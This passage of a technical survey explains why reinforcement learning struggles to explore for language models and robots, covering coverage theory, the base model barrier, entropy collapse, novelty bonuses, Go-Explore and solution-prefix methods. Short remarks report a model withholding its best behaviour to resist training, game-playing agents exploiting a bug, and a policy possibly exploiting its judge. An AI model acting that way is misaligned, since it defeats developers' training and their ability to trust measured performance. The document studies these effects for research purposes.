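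The starting policy spends about 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. It usually leaves j at once, so j is worth little under this policy, and the gradient strengthens staying in i. This raises the average reward but makes visits to j rarer, and the policy can learn to stay in j only during those visits. In Kakade and Langford's calculation, the share of time spent in j fell from 0.2 to as low as 10^−7, and the average reward plateaued at 1 for a long time.

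This did not require any rollout to fail. Every update raised the average reward, and the calculation used an infinitesimally small learning rate, so noise and overly large steps can't explain the result. So a policy that initially tries the better behaviour one time in five may still not learn it if something else improves first.

### When a flat gradient means a good policy

In both examples, the gradient is close to zero at a poor policy. It should also be close to zero at an excellent policy, so a small gradient alone doesn't show which kind of policy training has reached. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition that distinguishes the two cases.

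Write d*(s) for the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that the best policy spends in state s. Write μ(s) for the probability that a training rollout starts in s. The *distribution mismatch coefficient* is the largest ratio between the two:

$$D = \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

If training on the 50-state chain starts equally often in every state, μ(s) is 1/50 and D is at most 50. If training always starts at the left end, μ(s) is zero everywhere else and D is infinite.

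Their gradient-domination lemma uses D to bound how far a policy π falls short of the best one, π*. It applies when every action in every state has its own adjustable probability:

$$V^{*} - V^{\pi} \;\le\; \frac{D}{1-\gamma}\; \max_{\bar\pi}\; (\bar\pi - \pi)\cdot \nabla_\pi V^{\pi}(\mu)$$

The left side is the shortfall in value. The maximum on the right is the fastest improvement from moving π towards any other policy π̄, when rollouts start according to μ. A near-zero gradient guarantees that the policy is nearly optimal if D is modest, but there is no such guarantee if D is infinite.

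A companion result shows how bad the second case can be in a chain of H + 2 states with four actions. For every policy that picks the forward action less than a quarter of the time in each state, the gradient and many of the higher derivatives are at most (1/3)^{H/4}. For H = 600 this is about 3 × 10^−72, too small to distinguish from zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, although the policy's value is at least 75 below the best achievable. These are exact gradients, so taking more samples wouldn't help. Razin and colleagues' later experiments with exact gradients on language models encountered the same problem.

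Agarwal and colleagues note that this limit applies to methods that follow the policy gradient, not to learning in general. Algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX, which direct the learner to states it has rarely visited, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. Natural policy gradient also has a guarantee that does not depend on D, and needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps to get within ε of the best value. But that guarantee assumes the exact advantage of every action in every state. On the chain, a learner would have to reach the goal to estimate those advantages from samples, so the exploration problem returns.

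### Coverage in language models

A language model normally starts each rollout from the prompt, like a learner that always starts at the left end of the chain. Pretraining gives it a much better chance of finding a solution than a random policy has. Suppose a solution needs 50 correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each one right a third of the time succeeds about once in 7 × 10^23 attempts. At 80% per decision it succeeds about once in 70,000, and at 95% about once in 13.

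*Coverage* is how much probability the exploration policy gives to good behaviour. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient for the starting model:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_ref is the starting model, and π*_β is the best policy under a penalty of strength β for diverging from π_ref. The coefficient is roughly how many answers one must sample from the starting model to get a good one. In Li and Liu's setting with β at 0.1, the probability of one answer rose from 0.1% to 96%, which gives a coefficient of about 960.

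Their main theorem distinguishes the number of answers that someone has to score from the number that the algorithm has to generate. Good coverage is necessary to keep down the number generated, but not the number scored. In the worst case, any algorithm that obtains new answers only by sampling must generate a number of them that grows in proportion to C_cov, up to a cap set by the penalty. The only exception is an algorithm that scores a constant fraction of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text.

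The proof considers a problem with one good answer that the starting model rarely produces. An algorithm can try different parameter settings until one makes that answer likely, but the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Or it can sample from the starting model until the answer appears, which takes about C_cov samples.

Waiting for a better answer to appear need not require many scores. SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, generates many pairs of answers but requests scores only when a pair differs enough from those it has already scored. The number of scores therefore stays moderate however poor the coverage is. This matters when a score requires a human judgement or a long experiment, but much less in mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no work compared with generating it.

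Low pretraining loss does not ensure good coverage. Suppose each problem has one correct answer. One model gives that answer a probability of 1/4 on every problem. Another gives it a probability of 1 on nine problems in ten and one in a million on the tenth. Their average losses are almost identical, at 1.39 and 1.38. But with 16 attempts per problem, the first model solves 99% of the problems and the second solves 90%, and more attempts hardly help the second.

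Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this distinction precise in *The Coverage Principle* with the *coverage profile*. For a number N, this is the share of good answers that the model makes at least N times less likely than the target distribution. At N = 10, the share is zero for the even model and 10% for the uneven one. Drawing on the order of N answers and keeping the best succeeds if and only if this share is small. They also prove that ordinary next-token prediction tends to improve the coverage profile faster than it improves the loss, which helps explain why pretraining prepares models so well. But they describe the need for coverage in training methods like GRPO as less well understood.

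Coverage in this sense depends on what a model produces during training, not on what it could produce. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to improve a model that withholds its best behaviour, as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found in its experiments.

### What a rare answer costs

*The Coverage Principle* leaves open how the starting model affects policy-gradient training itself. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) answer this for a simplified language model in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. The model writes answers of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. Each prompt x has exactly one correct answer y*, and the reward is 1 if all N tokens match it and 0 otherwise. The model computes a fixed list of features for each possible next token and learns only a weight vector w that combines them, much like a network where training changes only the last layer.

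A further assumption is that some weight vector of length 1, given a correct beginning, scores the correct next token at least γ higher than every alternative. So a perfect policy exists, and the margin γ measures how clearly it separates correct tokens from the alternatives.

Training draws a prompt and an answer y, and updates only on success:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, r\, \nabla \log p_w(y \mid x)$$

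The answers come from a separate exploration policy q, and the update makes no importance correction. Let α be the probability that q gives to the correct answer. After T updates, for prompts where this probability is always at least α, the average chance of a wrong answer is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{f\,\alpha\,\gamma^2\, T}$$

where f is the share of prompts that meet the condition, and logarithmic factors are left out. The cost of reaching a given accuracy is thus proportional to 1/α. Going from a likelihood of 1% to one in a million multiplies it by 10,000. That is expensive but finite, and it agrees with the plain softmax gradient, whose climbing time from a low success rate p was also proportional to 1/p.

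An average over all prompts needs more than one value of α, because a starting model does well on some and badly on others. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore define the *likelihood quantile*:

$$Q_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\alpha : P_x(q(y^* \mid x) \le \alpha) \le \varepsilon\}$$

To find it, rank the prompts by the probability that the starting model q gives to the correct answer, and read off the value at the point a share ε of the way up from the bottom. To get the overall error down to ε, their best variant needs a number of scored answers of order

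$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{Q_q(\varepsilon)} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The method tries the current policy first and, if that fails, samples repeatedly from an even mixture of the starting model and random guessing. The random half caps the first term at k^N, the number of possible answers.

Whether a starting model is good enough depends on the target error, and the quantile Q captures this. For a target of 5%, 1/Q is 4 for the even model above and a million for the uneven one. For a target of 20%, the uneven model is the better start, with 1/Q equal to 1, because the target allows failure on the tenth of cases the model almost never gets right.

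Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards needs exponentially many scored answers for prompts where the starting model does no better than random guessing. Supervised pretraining on n labelled examples leaves an error of about 1/(γ²n). In the worst case, the likelihood quantile for any much smaller error is only k^−N, and reaching that error with outcome rewards takes on the order of k^N scored answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier and prove matching lower bounds, so no reinforcement learning algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. Better pretraining doesn't avoid it either. With too few examples, no method can raise the quantile above k^−N, and with enough examples, supervised training already reaches the target error without reinforcement learning.

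One synthetic experiment used 128-token answers, a vocabulary of 32, and prompts grouped around 32 centres. After pretraining, the correct answer in four of the groups had a likelihood below 10^−12. Policy-gradient training with outcome rewards then ran for 4,000 steps of 1,024 samples. It did not raise the likelihood in any of those four groups, though it improved results on prompts that began with a reasonable chance of success. This is unsurprising, because about half a million of the four million samples would have come from the four groups, and at a likelihood of 10^−12 the chance of even one success among them was about one in two million.

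The evidence from a real model is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and from Qwen3-8B, its post-trained version. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile over much of the range, but on the hardest problems both scored zero. Zero successes in 64 attempts is compatible with a success rate of 4%, so the comparison can't show that either model was unable to solve those problems.

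### Why feedback on every token removes the barrier

A *process reward* scores intermediate steps. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's version, a checker shows after each token whether the tokens so far match the correct answer. The learner can then try different tokens at each position until one passes the check, and move on to the next position.

With outcome rewards the learner has to get all N tokens right at once, so the chances multiply. With process rewards it solves N small problems one after another, and the costs add. What counts is now a token-level likelihood quantile, based on the least likely correct token in each answer instead of on the answer as a whole. Even random guessing gives the correct next token a probability of 1/k. The number of scored answers needed is therefore at most of order

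$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(Nk + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. In the synthetic experiment, Nk is 4,096, whereas k^N is about 5 × 10^192. Training with process rewards did raise the average likelihood at the four centres where outcome rewards had failed.

This large gain depends on a very strong assumption. A checker that is accurate for every beginning of an answer contains the whole solution, and a learner can extract it by calling the checker at most k times per token. Such a checker may exist for a computer-generated puzzle, but building one for an open mathematics problem may be as hard as solving the problem. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn an accurate process reward efficiently. Foster and colleagues also prove that exploring token by token can replace whole-answer coverage with token-level coverage, under an extra assumption about the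 form of the best policy.

### How good the starting model has to be

The theorems show that starting likelihood is decisive, but not how much pretraining is needed to make it high enough. To measure this, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter language model from scratch on 50 billion tokens in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They saved copies of the model along the way and applied GRPO directly to them, mainly rewarding correct final answers and giving a small credit for correct formatting.

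On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning worked once the model had been pretrained on 4 billion tokens, raising accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. By a common rule of thumb, a model of this size would be pretrained on about 20 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, when the supervised stage used one worked solution per problem.

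A model that starts with a 2% success rate succeeds often enough to give reinforcement learning something to reinforce. Bansal and colleagues used 32 rollouts per problem, and if every problem had a 2% success rate, nearly half of the groups would contain a success. A fifth of the training text was mathematics, which is unusually high, so a model trained on ordinary web text would probably need more than 4 billion tokens.

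Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, whether a run improved depended only on the random seed. In one failed run, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run, but the reward on held-out problems stopped rising at 10%, all of it for formatting.

Direct reinforcement learning also helped on MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems, but it performed worse than training that included a supervised stage. Bansal and colleagues tried to improve the starting model in two ways. A model four times as large scored higher before and after reinforcement learning but gained no more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the original model's pretraining raised the gain substantially. This fits the coverage theory well, because in that theory the outcome depends on the probability of correct solutions to the task, not on general ability. Across checkpoints,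 the starting model's chance of solving a problem within several attempts also predicted its performance after training.

In one experiment, going from 5 to 64 rollouts per problem made no difference to final performance, even on a harder set of problems that the starting model solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. This is compatible with the theory, because the model could probably solve many of those problems occasionally. At a success rate of 5%, five rollouts contain at least one success 23% of the time, which is often enough over a long run. More rollouts should matter when success is too rare to turn up anywhere in a run with few rollouts, but this experiment provides little evidence about that case.

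Two other studies suggest the same. *PRISM* (2026) tested six model families with and without *mid-training*, an extra stage on selected data between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Without it, reinforcement learning was much less effective, and most models stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the models only if every move was right. Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. When the total training budget was small, nearly all of it was best used for pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

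### Behaviour that becomes likelier without being tried

The main objection to the argument about exploration comes from the shared parameters in premise 1, which let updates generalise to answers the model has never produced. After one small update on a sampled answer y with advantage A, the change for another answer y′ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y') \approx \alpha\, A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y')$$

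where α is the learning rate again. If the two gradients point in similar directions, success with y makes y′ likelier as well.

Training on easier versions of a task can make the hard version learnable, even when random exploration would take exponentially long to solve it. Suppose a learner trains on chains of different lengths and uses the same parameters in every state. The random policy reaches the end of a five-state chain in 78 steps on average, so the learner soon discovers that going right leads to reward. Once it goes right 90% of the time, it crosses the 50-state chain in about 61 steps, although it never reached the end of that chain during training. Language models may transfer skills in a similar way. If a task needs the same skill ten times and the model applies it correctly 30% of the time, the model succeeds about six times in a million. Practice on problems that need the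 skill only once could raise the 30% to 90%, and the model would then succeed at the long task 35% of the time.

Some generalisation certainly happens. Bansal and colleagues measured accuracy on test problems outside the training set, so the whole rise from 2% to 18% came from updates on other problems. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, generalisation sometimes reached behaviour that was practically absent before. On hard puzzles, training brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong ones. *PRISM* likewise reports that one model, Granite-3.3, gradually came to solve training prompts that it could not solve at first. Neither result isolates generalisation completely, since a model makes a great many attempts in a long run, and a rare success on the same problem could have started the improvement.

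The worst-case theorems don't contradict these findings, because their assumptions restrict how much one success can reveal about another. In Agarwal and colleagues' chain, every state has its own parameters, so learning to go right in one state doesn't help in the next. The results of both Foster and colleagues, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, are harder to dismiss because they allow shared parameters. Their lower bounds rely instead on many feature dimensions and on a target chosen so that the answers already found reveal little about the missing one. The synthetic experiment had a milder form of this property. Its 32 groups of prompts lay in mutually perpendicular directions, and learning could carry over between them only through the part of the model that links each token to the previous one.

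Real mathematics problems are rarely so unrelated, and they usually have many correct solutions. Pretrained networks can also change their features during training, which the fixed-feature theorems rule out. The exponential bounds are therefore too pessimistic for a varied set of related problems. But generalisation has to start from some success, and it can also do harm, as in the two-state example, where learning in one state made the better state almost impossible to reach. None of these theorems predicts how much success on one problem helps with another that the model has never solved.

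## Ways to make a policy explore more widely

Researchers have tried three kinds of remedy for a policy that almost never succeeds at a task. They add random variation to single actions, deliberately search for new or uncertain behaviour, or start the policy from a better place, such as partway through a solution.

### Random variation in single actions

The simplest way to get more variation from a language model is to raise its sampling temperature. At temperature T, the sampler raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, a temperature of 2 raises the rarer one's probability to about 19%.

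Raising the temperature also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose a solution needs five unusual tokens, each with a probability of 5%, and 200 routine ones, each with a probability of 99%. At temperature 1, about one attempt in 24 million produces it. At temperature 2, the five unusual tokens together become 700 times as likely, but the probability of each routine token drops to 91%, and the whole solution becomes nearly 40,000 times less likely. Adding noise to a robot's motor commands has a related problem. It usually leaves the overall strategy unchanged, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so an arm that reaches for the wrong object still does so, along a slightly different path.

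An *entropy bonus* encourages variation through the training objective. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s)\, \log \pi(v \mid s)$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. H is zero when one token is certain, and log n when the model chooses evenly among n tokens. Training computes H at each position, averages it, multiplies it by a small coefficient and adds the result to the reward objective. Updates then push towards a wider spread of probability as well as a higher reward, but the bonus is the same whether the extra variation is useful or not.

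### Why training narrows the outputs

Without such measures, reinforcement learning often makes a language model nearly deterministic, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. Suppose the model solves the counting problem by formula in 20% of its attempts and by listing the multiples in 5%. Both methods earn the same advantage, but the model samples the formula four times as often, so the plain softmax gradient reinforces the formula four times as strongly and its lead grows. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage and links it to poorer calibration, a weaker match between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

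PPO's clipping adds to the effect. A margin of 20% limits a rare token to a tiny gain per batch but lets a token at 90% rise to 100%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Many developers therefore loosen the upper limit, and the runs in *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) that did so showed no collapse. Raising the sampling temperature is less effective because it only delays the collapse, according to earlier work reviewed in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

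Token entropy is one measure of exploration. Another is the *rollout branching factor*, the number of tokens that make up the top 95% of the probability at each step, which is used in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with two models trained from it: one with supervised training, and one with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Each was tested on 60 competition problems with 640 attempts per problem. Supervised training raised the branching factor but reduced the number of distinct final answers, so a model can vary its wording more while reaching fewer conclusions. The model with reinforcement learning gave far fewer distinct answers still, and its branching factor was no higher than the starting model's.

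Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, made this kind of comparison during training rather than with finished models. They counted the training problems that reinforcement learning had solved at least once, and compared the count with what the unchanged starting model solved in the same number of attempts. With 16 rollouts per problem in each pass through the data, ten passes give 160 attempts at each problem. They tested a Llama model and a Qwen model on 7,500 easier and 3,840 harder mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning was ahead at first, but after enough attempts the starting model had solved more of the problems.

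A problem with no successes gives no reward gradient, so if problems were independent, the model would keep treating it as the starting model does. The loss must therefore come from updates on other problems. Song and colleagues found direct signs of this, since the model in training gave fewer distinct answers than the starting model on unsolved problems. Part of that difference could arise because the two models leave different problems unsolved, but this doesn't affect the count of problems solved. Shared parameters let a success on one problem help with untried ones, but they can also make the model's answers less varied on the problems that still need exploration.

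### Rewarding what is new

A *count-based bonus* pays the policy for outcomes it has rarely produced. Counting whole answers would be useless, because almost every long text is unique. But Song and colleagues found that even a large sample contained fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, so they counted those. If N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to problem x, the bonus is

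$$b(x, a) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

On the counting problem, a model that has answered 53 a hundred times gets a bonus of 0.1 for giving that answer again and a bonus of 1 for an answer it has never given. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, the ordinary advantages are zero, but the bonuses still differ and training moves the model away from 53. The bonus therefore provides a training signal at the zero-reward barrier, but it favours rare answers, which are not necessarily correct. The model could also earn the bonus by typing a different number after the same reasoning. To prevent this, Song and colleagues exclude the final answer from the update, so that only the reasoning changes.

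This simple version solved more training problems than GRPO but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that rewarding repeat visits to wrong answers did harm, since a wrong answer stays wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive signal on its first three appearances and a negative one after its fourth. Across three random seeds, this version beat GRPO on nearly every measure from pass@1 to pass@32. The method needs a short list of possible answers, which proofs and large programs don't have.

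Video games have the same difficulty, because the number of possible screens is enormous. Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test, since a player has to make long sequences of correct moves between rewards. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier methods failed there for two reasons. In *detachment*, the learner loses track of a promising area before it has finished exploring it. In *derailment*, the random actions meant for exploring the frontier also disrupt the journey there. Their method, Go-Explore, separates the journey from the exploring:

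1. Shrink each game frame to a coarse image, and treat frames that then look alike as one *cell*.
2. Keep an archive of every cell reached so far, with the best route to it.
3. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones, and restore the simulator to that point.
4. Take random actions from there.
5. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace a stored route when a higher-scoring or shorter one turns up.

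Returning to archived states greatly shortens the search on the 50-state chain, where a random policy needs about 3.4 × 10^15 steps. Suppose the learner picks an archived state at random, takes one random action from it and repeats. With i states in the archive, it picks the furthest one with probability 1/i and then moves right with probability 1/3, so the next advance takes 3i tries on average. Reaching the end therefore takes an average of 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 49) = 3,675 tries, or 147 if the learner always picks the furthest state.

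The routes found this way are fixed sequences of actions, so Go-Explore then trains a policy from them in a version of the game with added randomness. On Montezuma's Revenge this policy averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player. When the cells also recorded the room, position, level and keys, the average rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

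The clearest comparison between Go-Explore and a novelty bonus comes from a simulated robot task. An arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. A learner with a count-based bonus, using the same cells as Go-Explore, also found none, although it ran for 50 times as long as Go-Explore's exploration phase. It never grasped the object reliably, so it could not reach most of the later cells. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained from them succeeded in 99% of trials. Since both methods counted the same cells, Go-Explore's advantage came from returning to them.

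Wide exploration also finds flaws in the task. In *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier version of the work, 57 runs completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In 51 of them, the highest-scoring route exploited a little-known bug in the game.

### Problems that fail 128 times out of 128

Restoring a saved state is easy with a language model, because the state is the text so far. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used this to train on very hard mathematics problems, after testing whether simpler remedies would work. They chose 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, failed to solve in any of 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each.

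When Qu and colleagues evaluated the starting model on these problems again, it succeeded in 0.57% of attempts. If every problem had that success rate, the model would still fail nearly half of them 128 times in a row. Ordinary GRPO on the hard problems alone could therefore find some successes, and it raised the average success rate to 13.55%.

An entropy bonus, combined with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, left about as many problems unsolved as ordinary training did. Entropy rose out of control early in training and stayed high. Loosening the upper clipping limit also raised entropy, and solved no more problems than the bonus. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of correct rollouts. One update cannot make a whole unlikely solution likely. It mostly raises the probability of tokens such as "Wait", which open a change of direction, and lowers the probability of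 the model's usual choices. Repeated updates flatten the distribution further, until the model explores at random. The change that prevents entropy collapse in ordinary training can therefore drive entropy too high when successes are very rare.

They also tried to maximise pass@k directly. In the version they used, each correct rollout in a group of n gets a reward of k/n. A wrong rollout gets k/n times the estimated chance that k − 1 of the others include a success, because the set of k would then pass despite the wrong rollout. The table shows the difference in reward between a correct and a wrong rollout in a group of eight.

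| Correct rollouts out of 8 | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no contrast | no contrast | no contrast |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.014 | 0 |

With k = 4, a lone success counts for more than in ordinary training, but the difference almost disappears once half the rollouts succeed. With k = 8, any success gives every rollout in the group the same reward, so subtracting the group mean leaves no update. No value of k helps a group without a success. In the experiments, larger values of k lowered both pass@1 and the number of hard problems solved.

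### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems to training lowered final performance on hard ones. When they added 256 problems that the model already solved about 30% of the time, performance on the hard problems improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. Pass@1 on the hard problems ended at 8.22%, compared with 13.55% without the easier problems. With about 1,000 easier problems, it ended at 2.24%.

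They attribute this to *ray interference*. Easy problems produce most of the successes and hence most of the gradient, so the shared network changes to suit them. The hard problems produce too little gradient to counteract those changes. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, the easy problem slowed learning on the hard one substantially when the two were unrelated, but much less when they were closely related.

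Some of the drop in the larger experiment may simply come from less practice on the hard problems. If all runs had the same number of steps, adding 1,000 easy problems would cut the hard problems' share of the practice to about a fifth. Less practice alone would not make progress level off, though, so interference probably accounts for part of the drop. The result also depends on the choice of problems, since easy problems help in some settings, such as finding paths in star-shaped graphs.

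### Starting from part of a solution

For each hard problem, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE) starts from a known solution, usually written by a person. Qu and colleagues cut it off at several evenly spaced points and keep the shortest beginning, or prefix, from which the starting model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. In half of the hard prompts, the model sees the problem and the prefix, with an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it. The other half omit the prefix. Training scores only what the model writes itself, so it never teaches the model to reproduce the prefix.

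The next table gives success rates in percent, all measured without a prefix. The hard problems are the training problems, and HMMT 2025 is a separate mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.57 | 7.42 | 29.06 |
| Hard problems | 13.55 | 32.89 | 31.04 |
| Hard problems with prefixes | 15.50 | 42.53 | 37.81 |
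| Hard and 256 easy | 8.22 | 23.81 | 37.19 |
| The same with prefixes | 14.32 | 38.93 | 38.12 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.24 | 25.12 | 37.03 |
| The same with prefixes | 13.98 | 36.42 | 40.45 |
| Supervised training on full solutions | 2.00 | 12.37 | 24.50 |

Prefixes helped most where easy problems had held progress back. On the hard problems alone, they added two points to pass@1 but almost ten to pass@16, so they mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. Gains outside the training set were uneven. With 1,000 easy problems in the mix, prefixes raised the HMMT score by 3.4 points but left the AIME 2025 score practically unchanged, at 62.0% compared with 61.9%.

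Supervised training on the same solutions left the model performing worse than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and worse than the starting model on HMMT. On NarrativeQA, by contrast, a short supervised phase helped a lot. Qu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the mismatch between concise human solutions and the long reasoning the model normally produces. Close imitation made the model memorise the solutions and left it with too little variety for later exploration.

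The model never learns to write the prefix, so it is less obvious why practising with one helps when the prefix is absent. Qu and colleagues suggest that it helps because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps. While completing a partial solution, the model restates the problem, checks the steps in the prefix and sometimes starts again. It therefore practises from positions close to ones it could reach without the prefix. Once it can finish from those positions, it only needs to reach one of them to solve the problem unaided.

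They tested this with a new instruction to continue from the next step without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the prefix. The model then did better on problems with a prefix but had a lower pass@32 on the same problems without one. In one example they examined closely, its unaided solution also shared fewer ideas with the prefix. This supports their explanation, because the change made the practice easier and the transfer weaker. But this is only one intervention, and an instruction that alters how the model writes may affect more than its tendency to go back.

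### Searching over whole strategies

Prefixes require a known solution. Two other methods try to vary the whole approach to a task without one. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score sets of answers instead of single answers. A second language model sorts the attempts at a problem by their reasoning strategy, and the score of a set is its average reward times its diversity:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \;\times\; \frac{\text{number of different strategies}}{n}$$

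Suppose that in a set of four attempts at the counting problem, the first three use the formula and two of them are correct. If the fourth also uses the formula and fails, the set scores 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If it lists the multiples instead and fails, the set scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each attempt's advantage depends on the average score of the sets that contain it, so a failed attempt can gain probability for using a different method. Under a pass@k objective, a failed attempt never gets this kind of credit.

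Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Poly-EPO's lead in pass@k grew with k and was up to 20% on some test sets. GRPO had fallen behind the starting model by the time k reached 32, and so had GRPO with a simple diversity bonus added to the reward. On multi-digit multiplication, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO.

This is consistent with the findings on hard problems. The score is a product, so when every attempt fails it is zero, however varied the attempts are, and gives the policy no direction for improvement. Poly-EPO does preserve alternative strategies on problems with some successes, and this may make a first success on other problems more likely because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them. However, it relies on the second model to judge which strategies are different, and the policy might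 learn to exploit those judgements.

Jiang and colleagues' prompt-driven exploration addresses tasks at which a robot policy has no initial success. It varies the instruction given to the policy while keeping the task and its reward the same. One policy picked up a nearby mug when asked to "close the microwave", as in a similar task from its earlier training. It closed the door when told to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", with no change to its parameters.

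A vision-language model finds such instructions by watching videos of the robot's failed attempts and proposing new wordings. Over ten rounds, it suggests five instructions per task, the robot tries each ten times, and any instruction that ever succeeds joins a pool. Reinforcement learning then mixes instructions from the pool with the original instruction, using the original more as the policy succeeds more often with it. Each rollout from the pool also trains the policy's response to the original instruction, so that the skill carries over. On ten altered tasks, before any training, the robot succeeded 6.8% of the time with random paraphrases and 29.2% of the time with the instructions chosen by feedback.

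With the new instructions, success on one of these tasks rose from 4.3% before training to 77.7% after 120 updates, while PPO with ordinary action noise stayed at zero. On another, the new instructions produced no success at the start or after 30 updates, but the policy reached 81.8% by update 120. Jiang and colleagues note that this success could have come from other tasks in the same run. On three tasks with a real robot arm, 128 rollouts per task raised average success from 15% to 45%, compared with 20% for ordinary PPO, although each figure comes from only 60 test attempts.

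The full results are much less impressive than these examples. The robot model GR00T had no success on 49 tasks before training. After training, it still had none on 38 of them with prompt-driven exploration, and none on 40 with action noise. Prompt-driven exploration solved five tasks on which action noise had no success, but failed completely on three where action noise had some. On programming problems, it led the ordinary method early in training but finished behind it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a new instruction can bring out only movements the policy can already make.

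### Is a supplied hint still exploration?

Qu and colleagues call their method on-policy because the model generates every token that training reinforces, but the starting points come from someone else's solution. A hint can also do much of the searching, as in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), which adds hints when unaided attempts fail. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.5% of attempts unaided and 20% with a hint. Sixteen unaided attempts have an 8% chance of including at least one success, while eight unaided and eight hinted attempts have an 84% chance. The model needs on average 200 attempts per success without the hint and 5 with it, so the hint shortens the search by a factor of 40, and the policy still has to do the rest of the search itself.

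This is consistent with premise 4, which limits training to what the exploration policy finds, because the exploration policy here is the model together with the hint. POPE does rule out the stronger claim that a model can learn only from behaviour it would have found by itself in a practical number of attempts.

Methods differ greatly in how much outside knowledge they add. *Beacon* (2026), a method for visual reasoning, gets a hint from a stronger model and deletes it from the input before the update. Training therefore makes the hinted solution more likely in response to the plain question. This is close to imitation, although the policy generated the solution itself. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) adds far less outside knowledge, since it takes prefixes from smaller models. These prefixes are sometimes misleading, but they still produce more groups with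 both successes and failures, and the larger model learns to recover from many of the errors. A prefix can therefore help by moving the model away from its usual approach, even when it contains no expert knowledge.

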